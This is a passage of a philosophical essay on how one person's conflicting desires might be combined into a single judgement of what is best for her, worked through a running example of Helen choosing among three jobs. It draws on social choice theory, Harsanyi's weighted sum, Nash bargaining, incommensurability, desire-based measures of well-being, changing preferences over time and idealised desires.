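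Dropping the ban on dictators produces a clear ranking and is close to what James wrote about tyrannical demands, but it abandons equal treatment altogether.

Another possibility is to give up the any-pattern condition, because majority rule works well on some patterns. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that an odd number of voters never produce a cycle if the options can be placed on a line so that each voter likes an option less the further it lies from his favourite. Voters' rankings tend to fit this pattern when they all care about the same feature, such as how hot the porridge is. Helen's desires count as separate because they concern different features of her options, so she has less reason than a committee to expect such a pattern.

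Weakening the ordering condition helps little. Allan Gibbard studied rules whose strict preferences must be transitive but whose ties need not be. He found that every such rule that meets Arrow's other conditions gives a veto to each member of some group of voters. If all three of Helen's desires had a veto, the rule could not rank any of her options above another, because her desires conflict over every pair.

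Helen could also give each option a grade for each desire, such as excellent, good or poor, and compare the options by their middle grades. This uses more information than a ranking but does not measure strength. If the numbers in her table are read as grades, A's middle grade is 1 and B's and C's are both 4, so A comes last although it had the highest total. The method assumes that "good for my career" and "good for my mother" mark the same level. Michael Morreau has shown that if the standards for awarding grades can differ widely, the grades carry no more information than rankings, and a result similar to Arrow's applies again.

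### Choosing a marriage partner

In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954), the mathematician Kenneth May looked for cycles in people's choices by asking 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. X was very intelligent, plain and well off. Y was intelligent, very good-looking and poor. Z was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. May described all three as acceptable, and presented the pairs at different times with changing labels. X beats Y on intelligence and wealth, Y beats Z on intelligence and looks, and Z beats X on looks and wealth, so a student who followed the majority of criteria would choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X.

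Seventeen students had cyclic preferences, all in the same direction. The other 45 gave consistent rankings. The group's majority preferences also cycled, favouring X over Y by 39 to 23, Y over Z by 57 to 5, and Z over X by 33 to 29. May argued that utility theory does not even approximately describe people's preferences in many economic situations, and that we should expect cycles when preferences depend on many criteria.

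His numbers are weaker evidence than they look. Suppose every student had chosen partly at random, with a 63% chance of choosing X over Y, 92% of choosing Y over Z and 53% of choosing Z over X, as the group's votes suggest. About 19 of the 62 would then have produced May's cycle and about one the opposite cycle, very close to what he found. Because each student chose only once per pair, we can't tell a student with a settled circular preference from one who was unsure about X and Z. Even if May's explanation is right, most students didn't choose by the majority of criteria, since anyone who did would have cycled.

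Asking people the same question repeatedly is a better test. In *Transitive mate preferences*, Wang, He and He had participants choose repeatedly between pairs of potential partners for short-term and long-term relationships. They compared four models that require transitive preferences with four that do not, and the transitive models fitted the choices better.

Cycles do appear when researchers design options to produce them. *Predictably intransitive preferences* (Butler and Pogrebna, 2018) used lotteries in which each option is likely to pay more than the next, in a circle. For example, suppose three lotteries each have three equally likely payoffs: 2, 4 or 9 for the first, 1, 6 or 8 for the second, and 3, 5 or 7 for the third. The first has a 5/9 chance of paying more than the second, the second has a 5/9 chance of paying more than the third, and the third has a 5/9 chance of paying more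 than the first. In some of the study's sets of lotteries, a cycle was the most common pattern of preference. So people can have circular preferences, but May's experiment does not establish that they usually combine criteria by majority.

### Are desires enough like voters?

Arrow limited his rules to rankings because he saw no sense in adding one person's utility, "a psychic magnitude in his mind", to another person's. Helen's desires are all in her own mind, so his reason does not directly apply to them. If she can compare their strengths, even roughly, she has information that Arrow's rules do not use. But measuring each desire separately would not be enough. Sen proved that the impossibility remains when every voter's utilities are measurable but nobody can compare them between voters. Similarly, Helen could derive utilities from gambles about one desire at a time, but these would not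 let her compare one desire with another.

In *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?*, the philosopher Gregory Kavka (1991) doubts that individuals have an easier task than groups, and questions the common assumption that a person's choices accurately reflect her underlying values. He argues that someone with conflicting desires can face problems with the same structure as those of a divided group, including Arrow's. She may also face an internal prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties each make the choice that is better for them whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. For instance, if Helen considered only her career when planning her weekdays and only her novel when planning her weekends, she might end up too tired to do either well. Kavka is right that consistent choices do not show that a person combined her desires well,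 since someone who followed only one desire would also choose consistently. But his parallel with groups holds only if desires resemble voters in the ways that matter for Arrow's proof.

Susan Hurley argued in 1985 that moral values don't vary in their rankings as voters do. A voter may rank the same candidates in any order, so a voting rule must handle every possible pattern of rankings. But a value such as kindness can rank a given set of actions in only one way, because how kind an action is depends on what the action is like. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports her point, a moral criterion cannot "change its mind" about them. If she is right, the requirement to handle every pattern doesn't belong in moral deliberation, and Arrow's theorem doesn't apply there.

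Helen's desire to advance her career seems to fit Hurley's description. The job abroad does the most for her career, and her ranking of the three jobs by this desire would change only if the jobs did. A taste fits the description less well, since someone who wants to live somewhere pretty could rank the same three towns in any order.

In 1976, Robert Parks, and separately Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, also proved versions of Arrow's theorem for a single pattern of rankings. These replace independence with *neutrality*, which requires the rule to decide two pairs of options the same way if the desires line up the same way on both. Her career and novel count in favour of A over B, and her mother's needs count against it. The same might be true of spending one Sunday at her desk instead of visiting her mother. Neutrality then requires the same result in both cases, though one concerns her mother's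 care for years and the other a single afternoon.

Hurley also rejects neutrality. But a rule that decides the two cases differently must use more than the rankings. It must take into account either how much is at stake for each desire or what the options are, and then treat some desires as more important because of what they are for. Her argument shows that a person can reach a coherent overall judgement, but it does not provide an impartial rule for doing so.

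A theory of what is good for people must also cover people other than Helen. Their desires form different patterns, so the theory needs a rule that handles many patterns, even if each person has only one. One could reply that the results for different people need not be related, as Ian Little said in 1952 about changes in a society's tastes. That would let the theory prefer A to B for Helen and B to A for someone whose desires rank those two jobs just as hers do. Defending this would require some other difference between the two people, such as how strongly they want things, and not just their views about some third job.

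Later work drops the assumption that each desire ranks everything. In *Plural identities and preference formation*, Binder (2014) considers a person with several identities, each of which may leave some options unranked. Helen's identity as a writer, for example, might give her no view about which pension scheme is better. Binder requires a rule that produces a transitive overall ranking from any combination of the identities' rankings. For each pair of options, some identity must decide the overall ranking when no other identity ranks that pair, and extra support must never harm an option. Every rule that meets these conditions copies one identity's ranking completely, including its gaps.

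She then tries a more equal rule, under which an identity decides the order of a pair whenever it is the only one that ranks that pair. Two identities and four options are enough to produce a cycle. If one identity ranks W above X and Y above Z, and the other ranks X above Y and Z above W, the combined ranking puts W above X, X above Y, Y above Z, and Z above W.

Binder avoids this problem by restricting which combinations of rankings a person's identities can have. Whenever one identity ranks x above y and another ranks y above z, some identity must rank x above z. A rule can then avoid both cycles and dictators by ranking one option above another only if at least one identity prefers it and none prefers the other. Helen's three rankings satisfy the restriction, but they disagree about every pair of options, so this rule leaves all three options unranked.

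### Harsanyi's weighted sum

A person who can compare gambles has more to work with. Suppose that each of Helen's desires, taken alone, gives her preferences between gambles that fit expected utility theory, and that her overall preferences fit it too. Suppose also that she is indifferent overall between two gambles whenever each desire alone would leave her indifferent. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955, for the members of a society, that overall utility must then be a weighted sum:

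U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + w₃u₃(x) + k

Here u₁, u₂ and u₃ are the utilities of the three desires, and k is a constant that makes no difference to her choices. The proof starts from the indifference condition, which means that an option's overall utility depends only on its three separate utilities. In expected utility theory, the utility of a coin toss between two options is exactly halfway between theirs, for each desire and overall. So moving halfway from one set of three utilities to another must move the overall utility halfway too, and the same holds for other odds. Only a weighted sum plus a constant has this property. If Helen also prefers whatever all her desires favour, none of the weights need be negative.

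The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that when two people equally deserve a benefit, a society may reasonably prefer tossing a coin over giving it to one of them outright, because the toss is fairer. Harsanyi's conditions rule out that preference. The objection has less force within one person, since Helen doesn't owe her novel a fair chance. The theorem may therefore be better suited to combining one person's desires than to combining different people's preferences.

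But it leaves the weights open. Harsanyi takes the overall preference as given and shows that some weights describe it. He does not derive the weights from the separate preferences, which is how he avoids Arrow's theorem. If we use the scores in Helen's table as utilities, three sets of weights give three different answers:

| Weights for career, mother and novel | A: job abroad | B: post near her mother | C: part-time work and the novel |
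|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| 1, 2, 1 | 11 | 16 | 14 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 13 | 10 | 17 |

An overall preference for any of the three jobs can satisfy all of Harsanyi's conditions. There is also no special reason to call the first row the equal weighting, because doubling every score for her mother would halve the weight that describes the same preference. Small differences in the weights can change which job ranks first, since all three tie at weights of about 1, 1.22 and 1.30.

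*Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) connects the two theorems. It drops transitivity, lets the rule choose lotteries between options, and derives a weighted sum from Arrow's other conditions. If the rule must also treat the rankings alike, the weights are equal. However, as the paper notes, this works only for preferences that ignore intensity. The rule would give each job in Helen's cycle a one-in-three chance, which treats her rankings equally but gives her no more guidance than drawing lots.

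### Bargaining between desires

The mathematician John Nash proposed a way for people to divide the gains from an agreement without comparing their utilities. Each party has a fallback, which is what it gets if they fail to agree. Nash's rule multiplies the parties' gains over their fallbacks and picks the outcome with the largest product. For Helen's desires this becomes:

N(x) = (s₁(x) − d₁)(s₂(x) − d₂)(s₃(x) − d₃)

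where d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the fallback scores. Doubling every score for her mother, including the fallback, doubles every product and leaves the ranking unchanged. The rule therefore needs no exchange rate between a unit of career and a unit of her mother's care. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026), which surveys such rules for systems that serve many users, calls Nash's solution an "intermediate position" within Sen's classification of what a rule needs to compare. It uses intensity within each desire, and it escapes the impossibility by giving up independence, because the ranking of any two options also depends on the fallback.

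Desires have no natural fallback. A buyer who rejects a price can leave the shop, but Helen's career cannot go abroad without her. One candidate is whatever would happen if she accepted none of the three offers. If that would be slightly worse for each desire than anything in the table, the products for the three sure options are:

| Fallback for career, mother and novel | A: job abroad | B: post near her mother | C: part-time work and the novel |
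|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −1, −1 | 22 | 35 | 30 |
| −1, −2, −1 | 44 | 40 | 35 |
| −2, −1, −1 | 24 | 42 | 60 |

Changing the fallback by one point can make any of the jobs win. When the fallback is worse for Helen's mother, the rule chooses A, the worst option for her mother. This makes sense in a negotiation, where a party with a bad alternative has to settle for less, but it is a strange reason for Helen to move abroad.

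The fallback could also be the worst option for each desire, which scores 0 in all three rows of her table. Every job is the worst for one of her desires, so all three jobs have a product of 0. Nash's theory allows lotteries, and the best one gives A about a 38% chance and C about 62%. Helen might treat these figures as shares of the coming years if she could take the jobs in turn, but the job abroad may not stay open. If the fallback is a random choice among the three jobs, bargaining can't improve on it, because any lottery that is better for one desire is worse for another.

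Bargaining doesn't remove the problem of counting desires either. A wins in the second row of the table. But if Helen counts caring for her mother and being near her as two desires with the same scores and fallbacks, the gain for her mother enters the product twice. The products become 88, 320 and 245, and B wins. With bargaining, Helen no longer has to decide how much each desire should weigh, but she has to decide how well each would be satisfied if she reached no agreement with herself, which seems no easier.

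### Choices with no best answer

Perhaps no correct exchange rate exists. Two options are *incommensurable*, in the sense used here, if neither is better and they are not equally good. The usual way to argue that such options exist is to improve one of them slightly. Suppose the employer abroad offers Helen a modest bonus, turning A into a slightly better option, A+. If A and B were equally good, A+ would have to be better than B. But Helen may prefer A+ to A and still think the bonus does not settle whether to leave her mother.

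Helen might have an exact exchange rate that she can't find by introspection. But some refusals to compare seem to be part of what a person cares about. Binder mentions Joseph Raz's claim that many people think ranking their children against sums of money is inconsistent with being a parent. Helen could feel the same about putting a price on time with her mother.

Philosophers disagree about how to explain these cases. Ruth Chang argues that options can be *on a par*, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. Two options on a par are comparable, but a small improvement to one need not make it better than the other. This fits the bonus case well, but it adds a relation that many philosophers think unnecessary. John Broome argues that "better than" may be vague, as "bald" is. Some ways of making it precise would put A above B and others would put B above A, so neither is definitely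 better. His account needs no new relation, but it makes Helen's difficulty partly a matter of where to draw the boundary of a word, and it is unlikely to feel that way to her.

James Buchanan objected to Arrow that requiring society to have an ordered preference treats it as an agent. The philosopher Isaac Levi (1982) considers the reply that groups sometimes are agents. Buchanan's objection could not help Helen anyway, because she is an agent. But Levi denies that even a single rational agent must resolve all her conflicts before she acts. In *Hard Choices* (1986), he allows her to leave several weightings open and choose any option that is best under at least one of them. If Helen has not ruled out any of the three sets of weights in the Harsanyi table, she may take any of the three jobs.

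Levi's test can reject options that a rule requiring unanimity cannot. If a fourth job, E, scored 4 for her career, 2 for her mother and 2 for the novel, none of A, B and C would be at least as good as E for every desire, so the unanimity rule could not reject it. But an equal chance of A or C would score 5, 2.5 and 2.5, which is higher than E for every desire. Whatever the weights, then, either A or C has a higher total than E, so Levi's test rules E out. Rough comparisons can narrow the choice further. If Helen is sure that a unit of the novel deserves no more than 1.3 times the weight of a unit of her career, C cannot have the highest total, whatever weight her mother gets, though she would still have to choose between A and B.

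"Either of these" is a disappointing answer from a theory that was meant to identify what is best for Helen, though it may be true. It also creates a risk over time. Suppose she has accepted A+. If neither A+ nor B is better, she may reasonably exchange A+ for B. If neither B nor A is better, she may later exchange B for A. Each exchange is permissible, but together they leave her with the same job abroad and no bonus. She could protect herself by refusing any option that is worse than one she has given up. But then two people with the same desires and the same offers may have to choose differently because of what each gave up earlier.

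## Desires that are gained, lost or changed

So far the example has assumed that Helen has the same three desires whichever job she takes. But a move abroad might give her new ambitions, and her wish to write might fade. If that wish disappeared, the raw totals for A, B and C would change from 11, 10 and 9 to 10, 10 and 5, and the job abroad would tie with the post near her mother. Adding scores ranks her options before and after the change, but it doesn't show whether losing the wish is good or bad for her.

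Desire theories usually start by claiming that, other things being equal, a person is better off if a given desire is satisfied than if it is frustrated. *Trivially Satisfied Desires* (Hemmerich, 2023) points out that this compares two outcomes for a desire someone already has, and has no bearing on whether it is good to gain or lose one. It can even fail to show that satisfying an existing desire is good overall, because people who get what they want often start wanting something else. Comparing Helen's sum of 11 before the change with her sum of 10 after it would answer whether the change is good for her, but this assumes that the sum measures how well off she is, and there are other measures.

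### Four measures of well-being

Hemmerich sets out four formulas, building on work by Jacob Barrett and by Willem van der Deijl and Huub Brouwer. In them, W is a person's well-being at a given time, dᵢ is the strength of desire i, and fᵢ is how far the world satisfies it, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).

- *Totalism* adds up the strengths of satisfied desires: W = Σ dᵢfᵢ
- *Proportionalism* takes satisfied strength as a share of all strength: W = Σ dᵢfᵢ / Σ |dᵢ|, where |dᵢ| is the strength with any minus sign dropped
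- *Differentialism* subtracts frustrated strength from satisfied strength: W = Σ dᵢfᵢ − Σ dᵢ(1 − fᵢ)
- *Anti-frustrationism* counts frustration as a loss and satisfaction as nothing: W = −Σ dᵢ(1 − fᵢ)

Suppose someone has a satisfied desire of strength 8 and a frustrated one of strength 2. The table shows her well-being at the start and after each of three separate changes.

| Rule | Start | Gains a satisfied desire of strength 5 | Loses the frustrated desire | Satisfies the frustrated desire |
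|---|---|---|---|---|
| Totalism | 8 | 13 | 8 | 10 |
| Proportionalism | 0.8 | 0.87 | 1 | 1 |
| Differentialism | 6 | 11 | 8 | 10 |
| Anti-frustrationism | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

Under totalism, she has no reason to care about losing the frustrated desire, and likewise a new desire that she can never satisfy would do her no harm. This conflicts with what van der Deijl and Brouwer call the "Epicurean intuition", that gaining an unsatisfied desire is bad in itself. The other three rules are consistent with this intuition, at least while all strengths are positive. But Barrett thinks aversions are a separate attitude, which we should represent by negative strengths. Proportionalism then gives strange results. Someone whose only attitude is an aversion of strength 4 to something that is happening has the lowest possible score, −1. If she also forms a hopeless desire of strength 4, her score rises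 to −0.5.

Anti-frustrationism is the only view on which a new satisfied desire brings no benefit. The philosopher Peter Singer once tentatively favoured this view, and compared it to a ledger in which creating an unsatisfied preference enters a debit and satisfying it cancels the debit. Nobody's balance can rise above zero, so a life with one small frustration seems not worth living, however much else goes well. Singer suggested adding a constant, so that well-being reaches zero only at some higher level of frustration, but he conceded this looks ad hoc. Christoph Fehige, who defends anti-frustrationism, accepts the bleak conclusion instead.

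### Anna, Beth and Gertrude

Severe depression often removes most of a person's desires. Hemmerich describes Anna, whose only remaining desire is to lie in bed all day, which she does. Proportionalism gives her a perfect score of 1, and anti-frustrationism gives her 0, which is also its maximum. Van der Deijl and Brouwer had already raised this objection to proportionalism. Totalism and differentialism do better, because they give Anna a positive score equal only to the strength of her one desire, far below the score of someone with many satisfied desires.

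Hemmerich's next case is Beth, a prisoner who badly wants to be free. She can try to escape through a tunnel, which will probably work, or take a pill that is certain to remove her wish for freedom. Suppose the wish has strength 10, her other desires are the two at the start of the table, and the tunnel has a 95% chance of success. Under anti-frustrationism, the pill scores −2 and the tunnel has an expected score of −2.5, so she should take the pill. The tunnel has the higher expected score under totalism (17.5 to 8), differentialism (15 to 6) and proportionalism (0.875 to 0.8).

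Hemmerich thinks it absurd to recommend the pill, and says that only anti-frustrationism leads to that recommendation. But proportionalism does too if all of Beth's other desires are satisfied, because the pill then guarantees her a score of 1. She can't score higher by escaping, and might score lower if she is caught. So both rules on which Anna's life counts as perfect can also imply that Beth should stop wanting freedom instead of seeking it. Similarly, if Helen's concern for her mother were her only frustrated desire, both rules would imply that it is as good for Helen to stop caring about her mother as to arrange good care for her.

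Totalism and differentialism have the opposite weakness, because they count people as better off when they form desires that are already satisfied, which Hemmerich calls *trivially satisfied*. His main example is Gertrude, who turns 80 and forms the desire to live past 70. Under either rule, she becomes better off at that moment by the full strength of the desire. She then forms desires to live past 65, 60 and 55, and benefits each time. Under proportionalism, she also becomes better off, unless her score is already perfect.

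People can want what they know they already have, though one might deny this. For example, they want to keep their friends' affection while knowing that they have it. Hemmerich still wants Euler's identity, e^(iπ) + 1 = 0, to be true, years after learning that mathematicians have proved it, because he finds it beautiful. Limiting the theory to desires about one's own life would exclude his desire but not Gertrude's, and giving her full information would not remove hers either.

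Excluding trivially satisfied desires creates odd boundaries. Dorothy's strong desire to live past 50 would count if she formed it one second before her 50th birthday, but not if she formed it on the stroke of 50. The exclusion could be extended to desires that are almost certain to come true without anyone trying to satisfy them. Under that broader exclusion, if Eve longs to see her friend Florence, meeting her for coffee by arrangement would be good for Eve, but meeting her because they happened to take the same train would not.

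Another reply is that Gertrude's later desires add nothing, because anyone who lives past 70 also lives past 65. Hemmerich answers with the case of Halima, who is adopting a child called Irene. Halima wants to care for Irene as her child and has also always wanted to be a mother. Satisfying the first desire guarantees the second, yet both seem to count. This is the double-counting problem again, and a desire theorist could reasonably treat Halima's case differently from Gertrude's. But even if Gertrude's later desires add nothing, her first desire would remain.

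In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist (2007) proposes a more promising restriction, on which something is good for a person only if she has a positive attitude to it, for instance if thinking about it makes her glad. Someone who prefers not having a headache to having one usually dislikes headaches but feels nothing about their absence. If satisfying every such preference were good for her, she could improve her life by acquiring more of them. The restriction also deals with the case of Lois, who became averse to being eaten by a dinosaur.

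A theory that counts only what genuinely appeals to people doesn't exclude Gertrude if she has a positive attitude to her long life, but then her case is less absurd. Hemmerich asks readers to imagine that she forms the desire without feeling grateful or glad, because those feelings might benefit her by themselves. Without them, and with nothing left for her to do about the desire, it is hard to see what her desire consists of. His objection is therefore weaker against this kind of theory, though it is strong against theories that count any desire.

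He doubts that a fifth rule would handle all the cases. If gaining a satisfied desire never does anyone good, nothing could improve Anna's life, because she has no frustrated desire left to satisfy. That seems worse than giving Gertrude some credit, which is a reason to prefer totalism or differentialism. Differentialism also has the advantage of counting frustration as harmful.

### Strong desires that pass quickly

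All four rules need a strength for each desire, and those strengths change over time. *Simple concurrentism* uses the strength at the moment the desire is satisfied or frustrated. On this view, an enraged driver who badly wants to shout at another motorist may gain more by shouting than a writer gains by finishing a book she has moderately wanted to finish for ten years. If the writer's desire weakens on the last afternoon, finishing then does her less good than it would have done that morning.

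A defender could fairly say that how strong a desire feels is a poor guide to how strong it is. Most people want to keep their jobs but rarely feel this desire until they might lose them. But this doesn't show that the true strengths of desires are steady.

Simple concurrentism must also handle desires that change while someone is satisfying them, as when a passenger's enthusiasm for a rollercoaster vanishes on the steepest part. Heathwood suggests treating each instant as a separate desire with its own strength. But if an instant lasts one second, a person who wants to play a ninety-minute football match satisfies 5,400 desires, while a climber who wants to reach the top of Everest satisfies one. The climber's desire would need to be 5,400 times as strong as each of the player's to do her as much good.

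*Stability-adjusted* desire theories use a desire's average strength over its whole life, and increase the result according to how long the person has the desire:

benefit = average strength × g(duration)

Here g rises with a desire's duration, but more and more slowly, so that weak desires don't outweigh everything else just because they are old. Suppose the driver's wish to shout has an average strength of 9 and the writer's wish to finish her book an average strength of 4. If g is 1 for a few minutes and 3 for ten years, shouting is worth 9 and finishing the book is worth 12.

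This creates an incentive to delay. If Helen wants to go for a run sometime today, waiting until evening makes the run worth slightly more. Supporters of the theory distinguish a desire that is not yet satisfied from one that is already frustrated. A thirsty person wants water now, so delay frustrates her desire, whereas someone who hopes to climb Everest before she dies loses nothing by waiting and may come to care about it more. Another objection is that a desire that grows from strength 1 to 3 has the same average strength as one that shrinks from 3 to 1, although satisfying the growing one seems better. Supporters reply that satisfying it probably feels better, and that people usually have a separate desire for that feeling.

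These are reasonable answers, and the theory fits ordinary judgements about books and road rage better than simple concurrentism does. But it doesn't specify exactly how g should level off. Helen may have wanted to write since she was a student and wanted her present career for only five years. The extra weight the novel receives depends on the shape of g, which her desires don't determine.

### Desires a person no longer has

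*Desire, Time, and Ethical Weight* notes that anyone who hopes to satisfy as many of her past, present and future desires as possible must compare desires that last for different lengths of time. She must also decide whether a desire still counts after she has lost it. When Parfit was young, he most wanted to be a poet, and this desire was not conditional on his continuing to have it. Years later, he asked whether the old desire gave him any reason to write poems. Hare imagined a boy who wants to drive trains, becomes a classical scholar, and is then unexpectedly offered a job as an engine driver.

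Such desires should arguably count equally because the date of a desire seems as irrelevant as the identity of the person who has it. Marrone (2023), in *Ordering Preferences*, treats neutrality about when a preference occurs as part of impartiality in ethics, and sees a tension between this neutrality and the way people shape their lives into a personal story. Another reason is that many desires, like Parfit's, are unconditional. Bykvist wants to be honest in the future even if he stops caring about honesty. If losing a desire always cancelled it, his present wish would carry no weight once he stopped caring.

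The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it would be "strange" for someone to base a decision partly on what they wanted ten years ago, and used this as an objection to forms of utilitarianism that aim to satisfy desires. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, argues that Brandt's view is too strong because it requires people to give past desires no weight in any decision.

An apparent counterexample to the view that only present and future desires count concerns a lifelong atheist, whom Pettigrew calls Bill. Bill has always valued facing death without religion, but on his deathbed he is terrified and wants a priest. On this view, he should call one. Brandt, who attributes the case to Parfit and James Griffin, suggests ignoring the new desire because it isn't "ideal". Pettigrew replies that if Bill's past desires have no weight and we ignore his present one, nothing is left to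 guide him.

But Pettigrew doesn't think the case refutes Brandt, because Bill may still have his old values and fear may be tempting him to act against them. Brenda, also an atheist, converts after seeing Michelangelo's *Pietà* and is then fatally injured in a car crash. Her change of values seems genuine, and few people would object if she called a priest.

Pettigrew finds a better counterexample in people who owe something to their earlier selves. Blandine spent years wanting to be a musician. She practised and studied when she would rather have been out with friends, and has now earned a university place. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music, and she now cares only about physics. Friends then ask her to join a band. Pettigrew compares her to Roshni, whose late grandmother gave up her own interests to educate her and hoped she would go to university. Roshni may reasonably let that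 hope influence her decision, and Pettigrew thinks Blandine may do the same with her old love of music.

An obvious difference is that the grandmother died still holding her hope, while Blandine gave hers up. Pettigrew answers that Blandine is a series of selves, each of which kept its values for as long as it existed. On that view, the two cases are comparable, but anyone who thinks that one continuing person can change her mind will find Brandt's view much less strange.

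### Lives that change the person who judges them

Future desires raise another difficulty, because a choice can determine which ones a person will have. Suppose that if Helen wrote the novel, her literary standards would rise so much that she would wish she hadn't written it, and that if she didn't write it, she would be content with that decision. Bykvist represents cases like this in a grid. The numbers below, which fit one of his examples, show how strongly she would favour each life, and negative numbers mean she would dislike it.

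| Life she leads | Attitude to not writing | Attitude to writing |
|---|---|---|
| Not writing | 0 | −2 |
| Writing | 8 | 6 |

Helen would prefer not writing whichever life she led, but she would like her life if she wrote and be indifferent to it if she didn't. If what she favours is good for her, the writing life is good and the other is not. Not writing therefore can't be better for her, even though her preference seems to suggest that it is.

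Bykvist avoids the contradiction by judging each possible life only by the preferences she would have in that life. He compares the 0 with the 6, the two numbers on the diagonal of the grid, and concludes that writing is better for her. Another reason to drop the principle that a constant preference settles the matter is that, with three possible lives, it can rank them in a cycle even if her preferences within each life are consistent.

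Bykvist's solution gives Helen a clear answer if she can compare how strongly different possible selves favour their lives. But he assumes that a person's attitudes keep the same strength throughout each life, and he explicitly leaves conflicts across time and newly created desires to be treated separately. Helen wants to write even before she decides, so her present attitudes conflict with those she may acquire. His method also favours any life that would make her sufficiently pleased with it, however little it appeals to her now.

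### A weighted average of selves

Pettigrew deals directly with conflicts across time. He treats a person as a group made up of her selves at different times, and the present self makes decisions on the group's behalf. She relies on her own beliefs about what will happen but replaces her own utilities with a weighted average of everyone's:

V(a) = Σₛ P(s) × [α₁u₁(s) + α₂u₂(s) + … + αₙuₙ(s)]

P(s) is how likely she thinks state s is if she chooses a, uᵢ(s) is how much her self at time i values that state, and αᵢ is that self's weight. The weights add up to 1. They can vary between states, because different choices produce different future selves.

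His main example is Aneri, who must choose between becoming a police officer and becoming a conservation officer. She would dislike the conformity of police work now, but she has read that people's values tend to adapt to their jobs. Suppose her past and present selves give police work a utility of 2 and her future self as an officer would give it 18, while every self gives conservation work 6. With equal weights, police work scores (2 + 2 + 18)/3, or about 7.3, which beats conservation's 6. More generally, she should join the police if her future self has more than 1/4 of the total weight. If that self valued police work at only 7, it would need more than 4/5.

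One argument for equal weights is that they prevent a person's preferences from changing just because time passes. Suppose that in the morning someone prefers a ticket for *Hamilton* to one for *In the Heights*, and in the afternoon she prefers the reverse. She may pay a little to get the *Hamilton* ticket and then pay again to swap it, ending up with a ticket she could have had for nothing. Anyone who always gives extra weight to her present self risks this, because her present self keeps changing. Fixed weights would avoid it, and Pettigrew thinks the only principled way to fix them is to make them equal.

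But he denies that being open to such losses is irrational. This vulnerability shows that certain offers would exploit a person, not that other preferences would serve her better in every situation. If nobody offered a swap in the afternoon, choosing *In the Heights* in the morning would have given her the ticket she wanted less at the time. This reply is convincing, because the mere possibility of a sequence of trades that leaves her worse off is a weak reason for a person to let selves she barely recognises govern her choices.

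Equal weights also have disturbing results. Suppose Aneri must choose between helping to reduce the oppression in her society and training herself to approve of it. With the same numbers, every self values the less oppressive society at 6, her past and present selves value the existing one at 2, and a future self who had learned to approve of it would value it at 18. Under equal weights, she should then learn to approve of the oppression. One could give zero weight to selves with intolerable values, but Pettigrew notes that milder cases would remain, in which a person seems to have sold out by abandoning her values for ones that are easier to satisfy.

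His own suggestion, taken from Parfit, is to give more weight to selves more closely connected to the present one. They may share its memories and beliefs, share its values on the matters at stake, or have made sacrifices that benefit it. Parfit illustrated the importance of shared values with a young Russian socialist who signs a document that will give his future estates to the peasants. Only his wife can cancel it, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks her to. Years later, he has lost his ideals and asks her to cancel it. Parfit thinks she should still refuse, because the older man is not, in the way that matters, the person she made the promise to, so he can't release her from it.

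Pettigrew presents these connections as things to consider, and finds almost no rational constraints on the weights beyond having to take a weighted average. Equal weights are allowed but not required. The main exception, which is closer to a moral duty, is that a person who has justly benefited from a past self's sacrifices must give that self's preferences some weight, and more if the sacrifices were greater.

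His definition of a sacrifice makes this duty narrower than it first appears. If Helen saved money in her twenties so that she would later write the novel, her younger self was making an investment, and she now owes that self nothing. If she saved so that she could choose freely later, it was a sacrifice and the duty applies. Pettigrew excludes investments because people shouldn't be able to create obligations by doing favours in the hope of a return. That makes sense between strangers, but it seems backwards within one life, since the younger Helen who saved for the novel would have more reason to feel let down if she never wrote it.

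Weighting by shared values has its own drawback, because it gives the most influence to the selves who already agree with the self making the decision. Helen at 35 and Helen at 60 could therefore weigh the same lifetime of desires differently.

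## Counting only idealised desires

Helen at 35 and Helen at 60 would probably disagree less if they both knew more. Some of her desires, and some of the conflict between them, may rest on mistakes about her options. *Idealisation* replaces a person's actual desires with those she would have under better conditions, such as full information. If idealisation removed enough of the conflict, the choice of aggregation rule would matter less.

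Suppose Helen wants the job abroad because she expects to do research there, but the job is nearly all administration. If she knew this, her career score for it would fall from 10 to 3. The post near her mother, which scores 4 for career, would then be the best option for two of her three desires, the one about her career and the one about her mother. The raw totals would be A 4, B 10 and C 9.

Information can also create desires. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, imagines having no wish to eat pineapple, though he would love the taste if he tried it. Eating it would be good for him, so his present desires are an incomplete guide to his good. He traces full-information theories back to John Stuart Mill, who thought the better of two things is the one preferred by people who know both. Hare and Rawls accepted some version of the idea.

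### Brandt's therapy and Railton's adviser

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt described a procedure for correcting desires, which he called *cognitive psychotherapy*. It starts with a person's present desires and all the available facts that could affect them, where "available" means accepted by the science of the day or supported by public evidence. The person brings these facts to mind repeatedly, as vividly as she can, when they bear on what she wants. Nobody may praise, reward or pressure her. Brandt thought people acquire many desires by association, and that repeatedly thinking about the facts would weaken desires with faulty origins. He called a desire rational if it survived this process.

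Brandt expected some kinds of desire to tend to fail his test, including those that rest on false beliefs, those copied from parents or the surrounding culture, those generalised from an untypical experience, and cravings exaggerated by early deprivation. If Helen wants recognition so much because her teachers ignored her, the therapy might reduce that desire. But if the craving persisted through every confrontation with the facts, it would be rational by Brandt's test, whatever its origin.

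In Peter Railton's version, from *Facts and Values* (1986), the adviser is an improved Helen, who has full and vivid knowledge of herself and her circumstances and makes no errors of reasoning. Railton asks what this adviser would want the actual Helen to want. The adviser's wishes for herself would be a poor guide, because an all-knowing Helen would have no use for a language course but the actual Helen might need one. In another article, Railton gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids.

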